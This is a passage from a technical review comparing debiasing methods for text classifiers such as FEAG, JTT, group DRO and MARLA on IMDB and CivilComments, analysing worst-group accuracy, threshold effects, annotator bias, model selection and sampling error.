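| FEAG, estimated effect | 15.3% | 63.4% | 89.4% | 10.1% | 79.7% |
| FEAG, effect set to zero | 33.3% | 68.0% | 89.3% | 11.6% | 78.9% |
| Repeated projection | 49.8% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 6.5% | 78.6% |
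| Group DRO | 55.6% | 73.4% | 82.3% | 44.9% | 73.2% |
| Subsampling | 65.1% | 74.2% | 77.5% | 28.3% | 77.3% |
| Deleting the feature | 69.3% | 76.8% | 78.7% | 15.2% | 78.4% |

(Focal loss gives less weight to examples that a small, biased model already gets right.)

On IMDB, the methods with the best worst-group accuracy have fairly low total accuracy, and FEAG with the estimated effect has the highest total accuracy. In the published IMDB table, deleting the rating has the highest average group accuracy, at 76.8%, and subsampling and group DRO also score higher than FEAG, although the two versions of FEAG are the highest according to the table's caption.

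FEAG's overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The marker agrees with the sentiment in 88% of the test reviews, so a rule using the marker alone would be 88.0% accurate, 1.4 points below FEAG. FEAG also correctly classifies only about 10 of the 63 negative reviews with a high rating, compared with about four for standard training.

Which method is better depends on how often ratings mislead. Based on the group accuracies, FEAG with the estimated effect correctly classifies 97.4% of reviews where the rating agrees with the sentiment and 30.7% of those where it doesn't. Deletion correctly classifies 79.4% and 73.8%, respectively. FEAG is therefore more accurate overall if the rating agrees with the sentiment in more than about 71% of future reviews, and deletion is more accurate below that. A developer who expects ratings to keep agreeing with sentiment that often has good reason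 to keep them.

That still doesn't favor the estimated effect over zero. The two versions of FEAG have nearly the same total accuracy, but setting the effect to zero more than doubles worst-group accuracy. If ratings were misleading even slightly more often than in this test, the zero version would also have higher total accuracy. With DistilBERT, the estimated effect gave 1.8 points higher total accuracy than zero, but its worst-group accuracy was only 30.7%, compared with 47.1% for zero.

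Setting the effect to zero in FEAG also does not really remove the rating's influence. If it did, the results should resemble those for deletion, but they differ. One likely reason is that the copies have low weight in training.

The classifiers were also poor at judging sentiment from the rest of the review. They were trained on little data and given at most the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of each review. Without the rating, BERT classified 78.7% of reviews correctly, while Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT, trained on ordinary IMDB data, reached 92.1%. A classifier that makes better use of the rest of the text needs the rating less, so deleting the rating might lower its accuracy much less.

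The results for "kill" are weaker evidence about the word's own effect. Deleting the word raised accuracy on harmless comments containing it only from 5.8% to 15.2%. Bansal and Sharma had strengthened the correlation by discarding 95% of the "kill" comments that a briefly trained toxicity classifier labeled as harmless, so most of the harmless ones left presumably look toxic for other reasons too. Judging by the published percentages, the test set has only 46 harmless "kill" comments, so FEAG's gain over standard training amounts to two comments.

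When the artificial marker's true effect is 50 points, accuracy can't show whether a classifier has learned that effect, even though knowing the right answer should make this the fairest test. Whenever the marker and the comment's content disagree, each new label is equally likely, so a rule that follows the marker alone is as accurate as a perfect classifier. On that test, the rule scored 87.9%, standard training 87.8% and FEAG with the estimated effect 87.6%.

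### How far to trust the estimate

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, tested similar estimators on synthetic sentences containing a feature that had no effect on the label but was correlated with a cause of it. When the estimator had data on that cause and the feature agreed with it 90% of the time, the Riesz estimate of the feature's effect was 5 points. When the cause was hidden, the estimate was 58 points.

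The IMDB ratings may pose the same problem. The reviewer's opinion influences the rating, the rest of the text and the label, and the text may not fully reveal that opinion. An estimate of 52.5 points could therefore be mostly spurious. Bansal and Sharma acknowledge that their causal assumptions may not hold for IMDB.

There is also a more basic difficulty with defining a word's effect causally. Typing "8/10" into a finished review wouldn't change the score the reviewer gave on the website, which determines the label, so in the strict causal sense the effect is zero. The rating is still excellent evidence of the score, and a classifier should learn how much it helps predict the label beyond what the rest of the text provides.

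Kumar and colleagues partly defend imperfect estimates. Their method penalizes any gap between a feature's estimated effect and its effect on the classifier's output. In a simplified linear version, they penalize each feature in proportion to 1/|estimated effect|, so a real feature with an estimate of 0.8 gets a penalty factor of 1.25 and a spurious one with an estimate of 0.5 gets a factor of 2. They prove that this version favors a classifier without the spurious features over the standard one if the estimates rank real features above spurious ones by a large enough margin. The proof assumes that the network has already separated the two kinds of feature. FEAG has no comparable guarantee because it trains toward the size of the estimate, not its rank.

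An identity term's effect on the label may also come from annotators' prejudice, and Bansal and Sharma suggest setting the target effect to zero when fairness requires it.

### Sentiment words that were never shortcuts

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK supports keeping real evidence in a different way. On IMDB, all ten patterns that passed its statistical filters were built on words of praise or criticism, such as "superb", "excellent" and "terrible". Reviews containing "stupid", "crap", "sucks" or "terrible" were negative 84% of the time, so these words look like strong shortcuts if judged by correlation alone.

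Ravuru and Srivastava could test eight of the patterns by editing, and BERT used none of them as a shortcut, probably because it treats a word like "superb" as one piece of evidence among many. It also used none of the five testable patterns as a shortcut on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review excerpts.

Ravuru and Srivastava debiased BERT on the eight IMDB patterns anyway. Seven of eight methods left its accuracy within half a point of the original 92.1%. The exception was LEACE, the projection method that had erased the sentiment information along with the words. Performance on other data didn't improve consistently. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on SST-2 from 87.8% to 89.0% but lowered it on tweets from 79.0% to 75.3%.

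These results come from a single run of one model, and none of UNMASK's ten patterns involved ratings or the names of actors and directors. BERT may well use rarer shortcuts on IMDB that the search did not find.

Still, the result is a reason for caution in using ordinary IMDB reviews to test debiasing. A classifier might do badly on a minority group made up of positive reviews that contain "terrible". But such reviews often involve negation, irony or a mixed verdict, so the low score could just mean that they are hard to interpret, a problem that teaching the classifier to ignore "terrible" wouldn't fix.

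A convincing test needs a feature that the classifier demonstrably relies on but shouldn't. On IMDB, this usually means planting a feature or selecting reviews to strengthen an existing one. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) plants such features and sorts its tests by how the correlation arises. In one kind, the label determines which token the experimenters insert before neutral words. The IMDB ratings resemble this kind, since the reviewer's score determines both the label and, usually, the number in the text. In another kind, which the "kill" comments resemble, the correlation comes from which examples enter the training set.

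## Does a higher worst-group score mean less reliance on the words?

Supporters of all four approaches report worst-group accuracy, but for different reasons. Those who train on the worst group or balance the data aim for a higher score. Those who want to remove a word's influence, or keep only the real part of it, use the score only as a sign that the influence has changed. That influence, or reliance, is how much the output changes when the word changes and the rest of the text stays the same.

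A higher worst-group score often comes with less reliance on the words, since a classifier that stops reacting to "gay" should flag fewer harmless comments containing it, but either can change without the other. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, conclude that some benchmarks of this kind do not meaningfully measure how well a method works.

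### Moving the threshold

Suppose a classifier gives every comment a score for its content and adds 0.2 if the comment mentions Black people. It adds nothing for a mention of Christians. The content scores are the same for both identities. Of 100 harmless comments, 70 score 0.1, 20 score 0.3 and 10 score 0.5. Of 100 toxic comments, 20 score 0.3, 30 score 0.5 and 50 score 0.7. The classifier flags every comment whose total is above a threshold:

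| Version | Harmless, Christians | Harmless, Black people | Toxic, Christians | Toxic, Black people | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.6 | 100% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Threshold 0.4 | 90% | 70% | 80% | 100% | 70% |
| Threshold 0.6, without the extra 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold raises worst-group accuracy by 20 points, but the classifier still ranks the comments in the same order, and a mention of Black people still adds 0.2 to a comment's score. The classifier also wrongly flags 30% of harmless comments about Black people, up from 10%, which is the error that debiasing is supposed to reduce.

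In the last row, the classifier treats the two identities identically, yet its worst-group accuracy is no better than at the start, because the worst group was toxic comments about Christians, which the extra 0.2 never affected. Borkan and colleagues' BPSN AUC rises only when the extra 0.2 is removed. For comments about Black people, it is 0.785 at both thresholds with the extra 0.2 and 0.945 without it.

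Adjustments like this produce large gains on real benchmarks. With two classes, multiplying one class's probability by a constant before picking the larger is the same as moving the threshold. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) applied such constants to trained networks. In one experiment, this raised a standard network's worst-group accuracy from 76.3% to 81.6% and left average accuracy at 97.2%. A more adaptive version reached 89.3% on the worst group, with an average of 94.1%. The paper suggests that existing debiasing methods may also mostly adjust predictions, without learning less biased features.

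Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments is especially easy to raise by flagging more comments as toxic, because the worst group is often a toxic one. Koh and colleagues got 69.2% from reweighting the labels alone, probably in large part because their classifier flagged more comments.

One partial remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages a demographic group's accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on non-toxic comments. This measure is less sensitive to the threshold. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), a method that adjusts thresholds after training lost 13.3 points of worst-group accuracy but only 3.2 points of worst-group balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy still depends on the threshold, however. In the invented example, lowering the threshold raises the lower of the two balanced accuracies from 75% to 85%.

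### What else changes when the score rises

*Change is Hard* used more than 10,000 trained models to test how worst-group accuracy relates to other metrics. It notes that worst-group accuracy is in effect a worst-case recall, the share of a group's examples that the classifier labels correctly. Worst-group accuracy does not measure precision, the share of flagged comments that are actually toxic.

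The table gives *Change is Hard*'s results for the version of CivilComments in which every comment mentions an identity. The LISA method trains on blends of pairs of examples. Calibration error is the typical gap, in percentage points, between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average group accuracy | Precision, toxic | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
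| Standard training | 63.7% | 77.7% | 57.8% | 0.900 | 8.1 |
| DFR | 69.6% | 78.1% | 52.3% | 0.895 | 16.6 |
| Group DRO | 70.6% | 78.5% | 49.6% | 0.888 | 12.2 |
| Resampling | 73.3% | 79.2% | 50.2% | 0.893 | 12.2 |
| LISA | 73.7% | 78.7% | 51.1% | 0.891 | 11.7 |

Resampling raises worst-group accuracy by 9.6 points but average group accuracy by only 1.5. The published accuracies imply that standard training catches about 70% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones, while resampling catches 78% and wrongly flags 17%. About half of the comments resampling flags are harmless, compared with 42% for standard training. All these comments mention an identity, so resampling, despite having one of the best scores, wrongly flags about 50% more harmless comments about the groups in question than standard training does.

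The four methods barely change the AUC, and any change is a decrease. So none of them ranks toxic comments above harmless ones better than standard training does, as we would expect if they mostly changed the threshold.

However, a flat AUC doesn't prove that. Identity terms help predict the label in this test set, so a classifier that stopped using them might have a slightly lower AUC even though it had become fairer. The overall AUC also combines all the identities. Measures for single identities would be more informative, but the results table doesn't include them.

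The trade-off with precision that *Change is Hard* calls fundamental does not appear in its own results on the waterbird photographs. DFR raised worst-group accuracy there from 69.1% to 91.0%, the lower of the two classes' precisions from 60.7% to 77.5%, and the AUC from 0.910 to 0.974. Bird and background are very strongly linked in the training photographs, with a Cramér's V of 0.87 (0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one), compared with 0.19 for identity and toxicity in CivilComments. The test photographs also show each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so a network that relies less on the background should improve on almost every metric. On CivilComments, the correlation is weak and toxic comments are very scarce, so a higher worst-group score is weaker evidence that a model relies less on the words.

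### Who bears the errors

Product of experts had a lower worst-group accuracy with UNMASK's patterns than with a plain list of insults. To see why, Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK's accuracy on each of the 16 groups with the mean accuracy of their three simpler ways of finding patterns.

With UNMASK's patterns, BERT was more accurate on all eight non-toxic groups, by 0.12 to 6.10 points, and less accurate on all eight toxic groups, by 0.90 to 5.86 points. The largest gains were on non-toxic comments about Black and LGBTQ people. Average group accuracy was between 77.6% and 78.2% for every source of patterns and 77.7% for standard training, so product of experts raised worst-group accuracy by seven points just by shifting errors between groups.

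Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that UNMASK's patterns suppressed the link between identity and toxicity more strongly. That would explain the result, and it would mean that the version that relied less on identity got the lower score. But a higher threshold for labeling a comment toxic would also raise accuracy on every non-toxic group and lower it on every toxic one. The gains would probably also be largest for harmless comments about Black and LGBTQ people, because classifiers so often wrongly flag them. The 16 accuracies aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

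The two kinds of error harm people differently. A false alarm may hide a gay man's remark about his own life, and if this happens often, people learn that they can't mention who they are. A missed toxic comment leaves abuse up and may drive its targets out of the discussion. The groups don't show exactly who is harmed, because the identity labels record only whom a comment mentions. A toxic comment in the Muslim group may attack Muslims, or it may insult somebody who was defending them.

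Worst-group accuracy gives a point of wrongly flagged harmless comments the same weight as a point of missed toxic ones, even though the groups differ in size. The 6.10-point gain means about 200 fewer harmless comments wrongly flagged, whether it belongs to the Black or the LGBTQ group. In return, the classifier misses at most about 90 more toxic comments about the same people. Many moderators would accept that exchange, but others, such as those who run a support forum for abuse survivors, might well refuse it.

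### Measuring reliance directly

Ravuru and Srivastava also repeated their editing test on BERT after debiasing. They measured how much each method reduced the average drop in predicted probability when an edit removes a pattern. For example, a 62% reduction would shrink a 50-point drop to 19 points.

The published reductions don't say whether they come from comments or from MultiNLI's sentence pairs, so the table sets them beside BERT's worst-group accuracy on both:

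| Method | Reduction in the effect of removal | Worst group, CivilComments | Worst group, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 59.0% | 62.1% |
| Retraining the last layer | 62.3% | 71.8% | 37.9% |
| Retraining the whole network | 61.9% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| Product of experts | 51.7% | 66.0% | 71.3% |

On CivilComments, the two measures rank the three methods in the same order. However, retraining the last layer and retraining the whole network reduced the effect almost equally, while their worst-group accuracies differ by nearly five points. On MultiNLI, the order is reversed. Retraining the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy 24 points below standard training. If the reduction in the effect from this method was measured on MultiNLI, BERT came to rely much less on the patterns but became far less accurate on the worst group.

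Three methods are too few to establish a general relationship. The figure for product of experts had a standard deviation of 22.8 points over three runs, so that method may not be worse than the others. A larger reduction also isn't always an improvement, because UNMASK's patterns for comments include insults, which a toxicity classifier ought to use.

Comparing BERT and RoBERTa gives clearer evidence that a model's worst-group accuracy can differ from what its reliance on the words would suggest. After standard training, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 3.3 points below BERT's. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that RoBERTa had learned the demographic shortcuts more strongly. Yet in their own editing test, removing any of the six patterns that contain identity terms affected RoBERTa slightly less than BERT. For example, removing terms for sexual orientation lowered the predicted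 probability of toxicity by 47.6 points in RoBERTa and 49.4 in BERT. These differences are small enough that the two models may rely on the terms about equally, but they don't support the idea that RoBERTa relies on them more.

### Whether the labels are right

All these accuracies are computed with the raters' majority verdict as the correct label. Bansal and Sharma used the estimator behind FEAG to estimate how much individual words change that verdict when the rest of the comment stays the same. A word that only names a group should have an effect near zero.

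| Word | Estimated effect on the chance of a toxic label |
|---|---|
| gay | 22.3 points |
| racist | 14.6 |
| black | 12.9 |
| white | 9.9 |
| hate | 5.8 |
| you're | 2.0 |
| president | 0.2 |
| guys | 0.1 |

Bansal and Sharma say the figures for "gay" and "black" may reflect annotator bias, with raters judging a comment more harshly because of whom it mentioned. The near-zero estimates for "president" and "guys" suggest that the method doesn't find an effect for every word.

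Other explanations remain. "Gay" can be used as an insult, and then it does make a comment more toxic. The estimate may also not account for something else about the comments that contain these words, and Kumar and colleagues found that a hidden cause can greatly inflate such estimates. "Black" seems unlikely to change a fair verdict more than twice as much as "hate" does, but the fault could be in the raters or in the estimate.

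Having different groups of people rate the same comments tests the labels more directly. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of Americans rate 25,500 comments from the Civil Comments archive. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and one as neither. The researchers selected a third of the comments for mentioning LGBTQ people and another third for mentioning African Americans. Each comment was rated by five people from each pool, on a four-step scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic".

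The African American pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least a full step on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did on 12.5%. Of these disputed comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 49% of the comments on which the pools agreed. The pools therefore disagreed more often on the comments that determine worst-group accuracy.

Goyal and colleagues found that the pools disagreed considerably about particular comments, in both directions, but differed only slightly in overall strictness, so the results don't show that outsiders label too many comments as toxic. On the disputed comments, the control pool found more toxicity than the African American pool (7.2% of comments versus 4.5%) and the LGBTQ pool (6.6% versus 5.3%). But over all comments, its odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool and not significantly different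 from those of the African American pool. If the LGBTQ pool had a 20% chance of calling a comment toxic, an odds ratio of 0.957 would give the control pool a 19.3% chance.

A rater's identity is also only a rough guide to how they judge a comment. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) treats identity and belief as separate influences. Its two online studies of Americans examine how race, gender, political leaning and personal beliefs affect ratings of anti-Black language, African American English and vulgar words. If beliefs matter, two pools of raters with the same demographics could still produce different labels. Choosing raters for their expertise can still leave racial disparities. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a classifier trained on experts' labels flagged tweets in language associated with Black Americans as sexist almost twice as often as tweets in language associated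 with white Americans.

A classifier can get a high score by copying raters' biases. Suppose a test set has 100 comments about gay people, of which 20 are abusive and 80 harmless, and raters wrongly label 10 of the harmless ones as toxic because of their subject. The test set then has 30 comments labeled toxic and 70 labeled non-toxic. A classifier that judges every comment correctly matches all 70 non-toxic labels but only 20 of the 30 toxic ones, or 67%. A classifier that has learned the raters' prejudice gets 100% on both groups. The second classifier would have the higher worst-group accuracy, although only the first ignores the word "gay".

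Random test splits can't reveal these labelling errors, since the same raters labelled the training and test comments. Putting more weight on comments that mention LGBTQ people and are labelled toxic would make the problem worse in training, because a fair classifier's correct predictions on the mislabelled comments keep being counted as errors. IMDB largely avoids the problem, since each label comes from the reviewer's own score.

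### Measurements that would help

Counterfactual edits come closest to measuring reliance as defined. For CivilComments, a tester would change only the identity term in each comment and record how much the classifier's score changes. In the invented example, the score changes by 0.2 regardless of the threshold. Each edit should change only one pattern, and people would need to check that the comment still makes sense and deserves the same label. Reporting the results by identity would show whether a method had reduced the influence of "gay" but not that of "Muslim".

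A fair comparison also needs to remove the effect of the threshold. The BPSN and BNSP AUCs for each identity do this without requiring any edits. Another simple control is to choose the threshold for standard training that gives the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation data, so that it has the same advantage as the debiasing methods. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* compares methods along the whole trade-off curve between average and worst-group accuracy. If a debiasing method still beats standard training in such a comparison, moving the threshold can't be the reason.

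Neither measurement fully deals with biased labels. An edit test needs no toxicity labels to calculate the change in score, but AUCs depend on them as much as accuracies do. For AUCs and accuracies, people who know the subject need to relabel the test groups. Goyal and colleagues have published all 382,500 of their individual ratings, so researchers could already score a classifier on comments about LGBTQ people against LGBTQ raters' verdicts and see whether a method keeps its lead. They would first have to exclude any comments the classifier saw in training.

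That data would support only a limited test. It covers two of the eight identities, and all the raters were aged 18 to 35. Every pool's average rating also put few comments on the toxic side of the scale, about 2% where the pools agreed and 5% to 7% where they disagreed most. The toxic groups, where CivilComments classifiers often do worst, would therefore be small.

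## Do the rankings of methods hold across papers, datasets and larger models?

Much of the difference between methods' published scores on CivilComments comes from how researchers prepared the data and chose among their trained models, and some of it is chance. A developer who picks the method with the highest published score may therefore not get the one that debiases best.

### Standard training and JTT in five papers

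JTT, which trains a second model with extra weight on the first model's errors, appears next to standard training in many comparisons. One is by Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*. Another is by Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, which presents the method that Jo and colleagues list as LEIA under a new name, MARLA. The table gives the worst-group accuracies from these two papers and three earlier ones:

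| Paper | Data and groups | Basis for choosing the model | Standard training | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | All comments, 16 groups | Worst group | 57.4% | 69.3% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | All comments, probably 16 groups | Worst group | 61.3% | 67.8% |
| *Change is Hard* | Comments that mention an identity, 16 groups | Worse of the two classes | 63.2% | 51.0% |
| Jung and colleagues | All comments, four groups | None (end of training) | 57.4% | 63.7% |
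| Gourabathina and colleagues | Probably all comments, 16 groups | Groups for one identity | 48.0% | 57.6–57.8% |

JTT beats standard training by 12 points in the first row and trails it by 12 in the third.

In Jo and colleagues' group counts, 17.6% of the training examples that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 11.3% of the full set. A classifier trained on a higher share of toxic examples tends to flag more comments, which may partly explain why standard training scores a few points higher in *Change is Hard* than in most papers.

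The same difference could hurt JTT. On the full data, JTT's extra weight on the first model's errors raised the toxic share of the training data to about 43%. On the smaller set, the same weight would raise it to 56%. JTT's average accuracy there was only 79.0%, lower than a classifier would get by never flagging anything, so it must have flagged many harmless comments. Its worst group was therefore probably a harmless one. *Change is Hard* tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, which may not have been enough to find a good one for JTT.

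JTT also depends on when the first model stops training. Ravuru and Srivastava left it out of their CivilComments comparison because BERT's error rate of about 3% was too low for the method to work. This is presumably the error rate on the training data, since BERT misclassified more than 7% of their test comments. Liu and colleagues' first model misclassified about 11% of the training comments, which gave the second model far more errors to learn from.

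Jung and colleagues report 57.4% worst-group accuracy and 92.6% average accuracy for standard training. These figures are identical to those in Liu and colleagues' paper and probably come from it. If so, Jung and colleagues' table compares a standard training score on 16 groups with other scores on four, and it is easier to score well on four groups.

This matters for their own method, which repairs an already trained classifier. The method first trains a separate model for only five passes through the data, using a loss that encourages it to rely on the shortcut. For each training example, it estimates how much higher this model's loss on that example would be if the example had been left out of training. Examples that contradict the shortcut tend to have high values. The method takes the 100 highest in each class, repeats this with two more models, and keeps the examples that were selected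 all three times. It then fine-tunes the original classifier on these examples and random examples from the rest of the data.

Applying this to a classifier trained with JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 78.5% but lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 86.9%. Some of the worst-group gain may again come from balancing the labels, since the method starts by picking the same number of examples from each class. The 78.5% looks better than any result in Jo and colleagues' table, but a carefully stopped version of group DRO has scored about 80% on four groups.

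### Choosing a model with group labels

A training method yields many classifiers, because researchers try several settings and save the model at several points in each run. They then keep the version that does best on validation data. If they choose it by worst-group accuracy, they need group labels for the validation data, so those labels affect the result even when the method, like JTT, ignores groups during training. For this reason, *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes JTT and DFR as "validation-group-supervised" and lists them separately from methods that use no group labels.

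An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a single training run on CivilComments produces three saved versions:

| Version | Average accuracy | Accuracy on harmless comments | Accuracy on toxic comments | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 92.7% | 97.5% | 55% | 46% (toxic, Christians) |
| Middle | 90.9% | 93% | 74% | 66% (toxic, Christians) |
| Late | 88.0% | 89% | 80% | 64% (harmless, Black people) |

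The same training method yields a reported worst-group accuracy of 46% if someone picks the early version by average accuracy, and 66% if they use group labels to pick the middle version.

*Change is Hard* proposes worst-class accuracy as a substitute that needs no group labels. It is the lower of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments. In the example, selecting by this measure picks the late version, which loses only two points.

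*Change is Hard* also tested the idea on real training runs, using different scores to decide when to stop. On CivilComments, stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 3.2 points below the best achievable, on average over the methods. The gap was 13.7 points when stopping at the highest average accuracy and 8.2 at the highest AUC. Worst-class accuracy probably does well here because the worst group is so often a toxic one. The 3.2-point average has a standard deviation of 5.2, so some methods lose much more than others, and a loss of that size can change which method ranks first.

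Removing the group labels altogether changes the order considerably, as these worst-group accuracies from *Change is Hard* show:

| Method | With group labels | Without group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7% | 63.2% |
| DFR | 69.6% | 64.4% |
| Group DRO | 70.6% | 61.5% |
| Resampling | 73.3% | 61.0% |
| LISA | 73.7% | 65.8% |

Without group labels, resampling drops from second place to last. Methods designed for groups can then use only the two classes, so group DRO tries to improve the class with worse performance, and resampling draws toxic and harmless comments equally often. LISA normally uses group labels to choose which examples to blend. Without them, it scores exactly the same as mixup, a simpler blending method, on all 12 datasets in the comparison.

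Surprisingly, drawing the classes equally often did worse than standard training, although similar balancing had raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points in Koh and colleagues' experiments and by six in Idrissi and colleagues'. Full balancing may overcorrect on data that already contain more toxic comments. The best of the 17 methods without group labels was a milder reweighting based on the square root of class size, which reached 68.6%.

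### When only some groups are known

A developer may know about only some vulnerable groups. Gourabathina and colleagues simulate this by revealing only one identity in the validation data while testing on all 16 groups. They also prove that any set of groups contains at least one whose omission has one of two results. Either standard training already minimizes the highest loss among the remaining groups, so group DRO can't lower it, or group DRO could choose a solution with a higher loss on the omitted group than standard training gives. The proof doesn't establish which group this is or how large the harm would be.

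Their worst-group accuracies on CivilComments are:

| Method | No identity known | One identity known | All identities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.2% | 48.0% | 63.2% |
| JTT | 51.0% | 57.6–57.8% | 69.3% |
| AFR | – | 38.1–38.4% | 68.7% |
| MARLA | 71.6% | 65.2–66.8% | 72.9% |

The average accuracies suggest that the columns use different versions of the data. Standard training averages 85.4% in the first and last columns, as it does on the version that keeps only comments mentioning an identity, and 92.3% in the middle column, which is typical of the full data. This difference would explain why standard training's worst-group accuracy falls 15 points when the developer learns about one identity and recovers when the developer learns about the rest. In the first column, the worst-group scores for standard training and JTT match those in *Change is Hard*, including the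 standard deviations. The last column's JTT score is the one Liu and colleagues published.

MARLA's average accuracy is about 90% or higher throughout, so it was almost certainly trained on the full data. Its 8.4-point lead over standard training in the first column is therefore between classifiers with different training sets. The middle column offers a fairer comparison because all its average accuracies are typical of the full data. MARLA beats the next-best method by 2.4 points when the one known identity is LGBTQ and by 1.1 points when it is Muslim, but trails the best method by 0.9 points when it is Black. Most of the competing scores have standard deviations of two to four points.

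MARLA did better with no identity known than with one. Without group labels, Gourabathina and colleagues chose its settings by worst-class accuracy, which counts every toxic comment. With one identity known, they considered only comments that mention it. Classifiers tend to catch more of the abuse that mentions Black people than of the abuse that mentions Christians, so a model that looks well balanced on comments mentioning Black people may still miss a lot of the abuse that mentions Christians. Choosing settings with a partial list of groups can therefore work worse than using the toxicity labels alone.

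### Sampling error

Even a perfectly matched comparison has to estimate each group's accuracy from a limited number of comments. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is p and the test set has n comments from that group, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The smallest test group in WILDS has 520 comments. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error for that group is √(0.7 × 0.3/520), or 2.0 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 66% to 74%. In Jo and colleagues' table, ten of the 11 debiasing methods have worst-group accuracies between 68.7% and 72.9%, all within that interval.

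The worst group may be a larger one, such as the 1,260 toxic comments that mention Christians, for which the standard error is 1.3 points. But the formula treats comments as independent, and WILDS keeps all the comments on an article together. Comments in the same thread often resemble each other, so the true error is probably somewhat larger than the formula gives.

Published standard deviations usually measure how much a score changes when researchers retrain with a different random seed and test on the same comments. They don't cover the error that comes from testing on only one sample of comments. LEIA's standard deviation of 0.2 points shows that its training is stable, but a new sample of comments could still move its score by several points.

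When two methods are tested on the same comments, their scores share much of the same sampling error, so the difference between them is more reliable than either score. That difference depends only on the comments where the methods disagree. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 78 of the 520 comments, and one is right on 44 of them and the other on 34. The first leads by about two points, but the standard error of that lead is 1.7 points. Published tables rarely allow this calculation because they give accuracies, not individual predictions.

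The lowest of several noisy scores is also biased downward, because it tends to come from a group that scored low by chance. If all 16 groups had a true accuracy of 70%, with independent errors and a standard error of two points, the reported worst-group accuracy would average 66.5%. The bias is much smaller when one group is clearly the worst. It would be about 0.2 points with group accuracies and sizes like those Koh and colleagues reported for their class-balanced model. Worst-group accuracy therefore understates the improvement from a method that makes group accuracies more equal.

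Choosing the best of many methods creates a bias in the other direction. Chance probably makes the top score among ten equally good methods too high, by about 1.5 standard errors on average if their errors are independent.

The same problem in validation data affects which model researchers keep. The smallest validation group in CivilComments has 162 comments, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 3.6 points. The problem is more extreme in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which compares correction methods on images. Some of its validation sets had only two examples per minority group, so a group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Several methods gave erratic results, which the study attributes to unreliable model selection.

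Sampling error can't explain the gap of ten or more points between standard training and the better debiasing methods, but it does make the order among those methods mostly uninformative.

### Bell and colleagues' tests of the benchmarks

More test comments would reduce the noise, but the ranking could still be specific to one dataset. Bell and colleagues noticed that the best methods differ between popular benchmarks. In the published scores they analyzed, DFR was the best method on the waterbird photographs and the second-worst on another image benchmark, NICO++. This difference depends on the setup, since DFR scores highest on both benchmarks in *Change is Hard*'s results without group labels.

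They propose three tests that a benchmark for spurious correlations should pass:

1. Standard training should fail on some groups, so its accuracy should vary widely between them.
2. Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies, or the benchmark can't tell them apart.
3. The benchmark should rank methods much as other benchmarks do when spurious correlations make them about equally hard.

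The third test requires a measure of how much of the difficulty comes from the correlation. Bell and colleagues train one model in the standard way and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. They then compare how well the two predict the correct labels in the worst test group:

K = log [P(labels | texts, reweighted model) / P(labels | texts, standard model)]

For a single comment, K would be about 1 if the reweighted model gave the correct label a probability of 68% and the standard model gave it 25%, because ln(0.68/0.25) ≈ 1. A value near zero means reweighting doesn't help, so something else must make the task hard.

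On photographs, K behaved as intended. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the link between birds and backgrounds, and fell when they made the shortcut harder to use by adding noise to the backgrounds. K was also the same for the original waterbird dataset and a copy they built with urban and rural backgrounds instead of water and land.

For each pair of benchmarks, they then calculated the correlation between the methods' scores on the two and compared it with the difference in K. If a benchmark is valid, the correlation should fall as the difference grows. The last number in each row below measures how steeply it falls, and the two spreads are standard deviations in percentage points.

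| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

CivilComments passes all three tests. MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, passes the first two and fails the third. Its K is slightly negative, so the reweighted model predicted the worst group's labels slightly worse than the standard model did. ImageNetBG, a set of photographs with misleading backgrounds, fails all three.

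Bell and colleagues suggest that developers calculate K for their own data and use the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. The method chosen this way was the best, or tied for best, on five of the eight datasets where they tested the approach. They could not test it on CivilComments. K depends on the type of model, so they don't compare values from BERT with values from the image networks, and the only other text benchmark, MultiNLI, had failed their validity checks.

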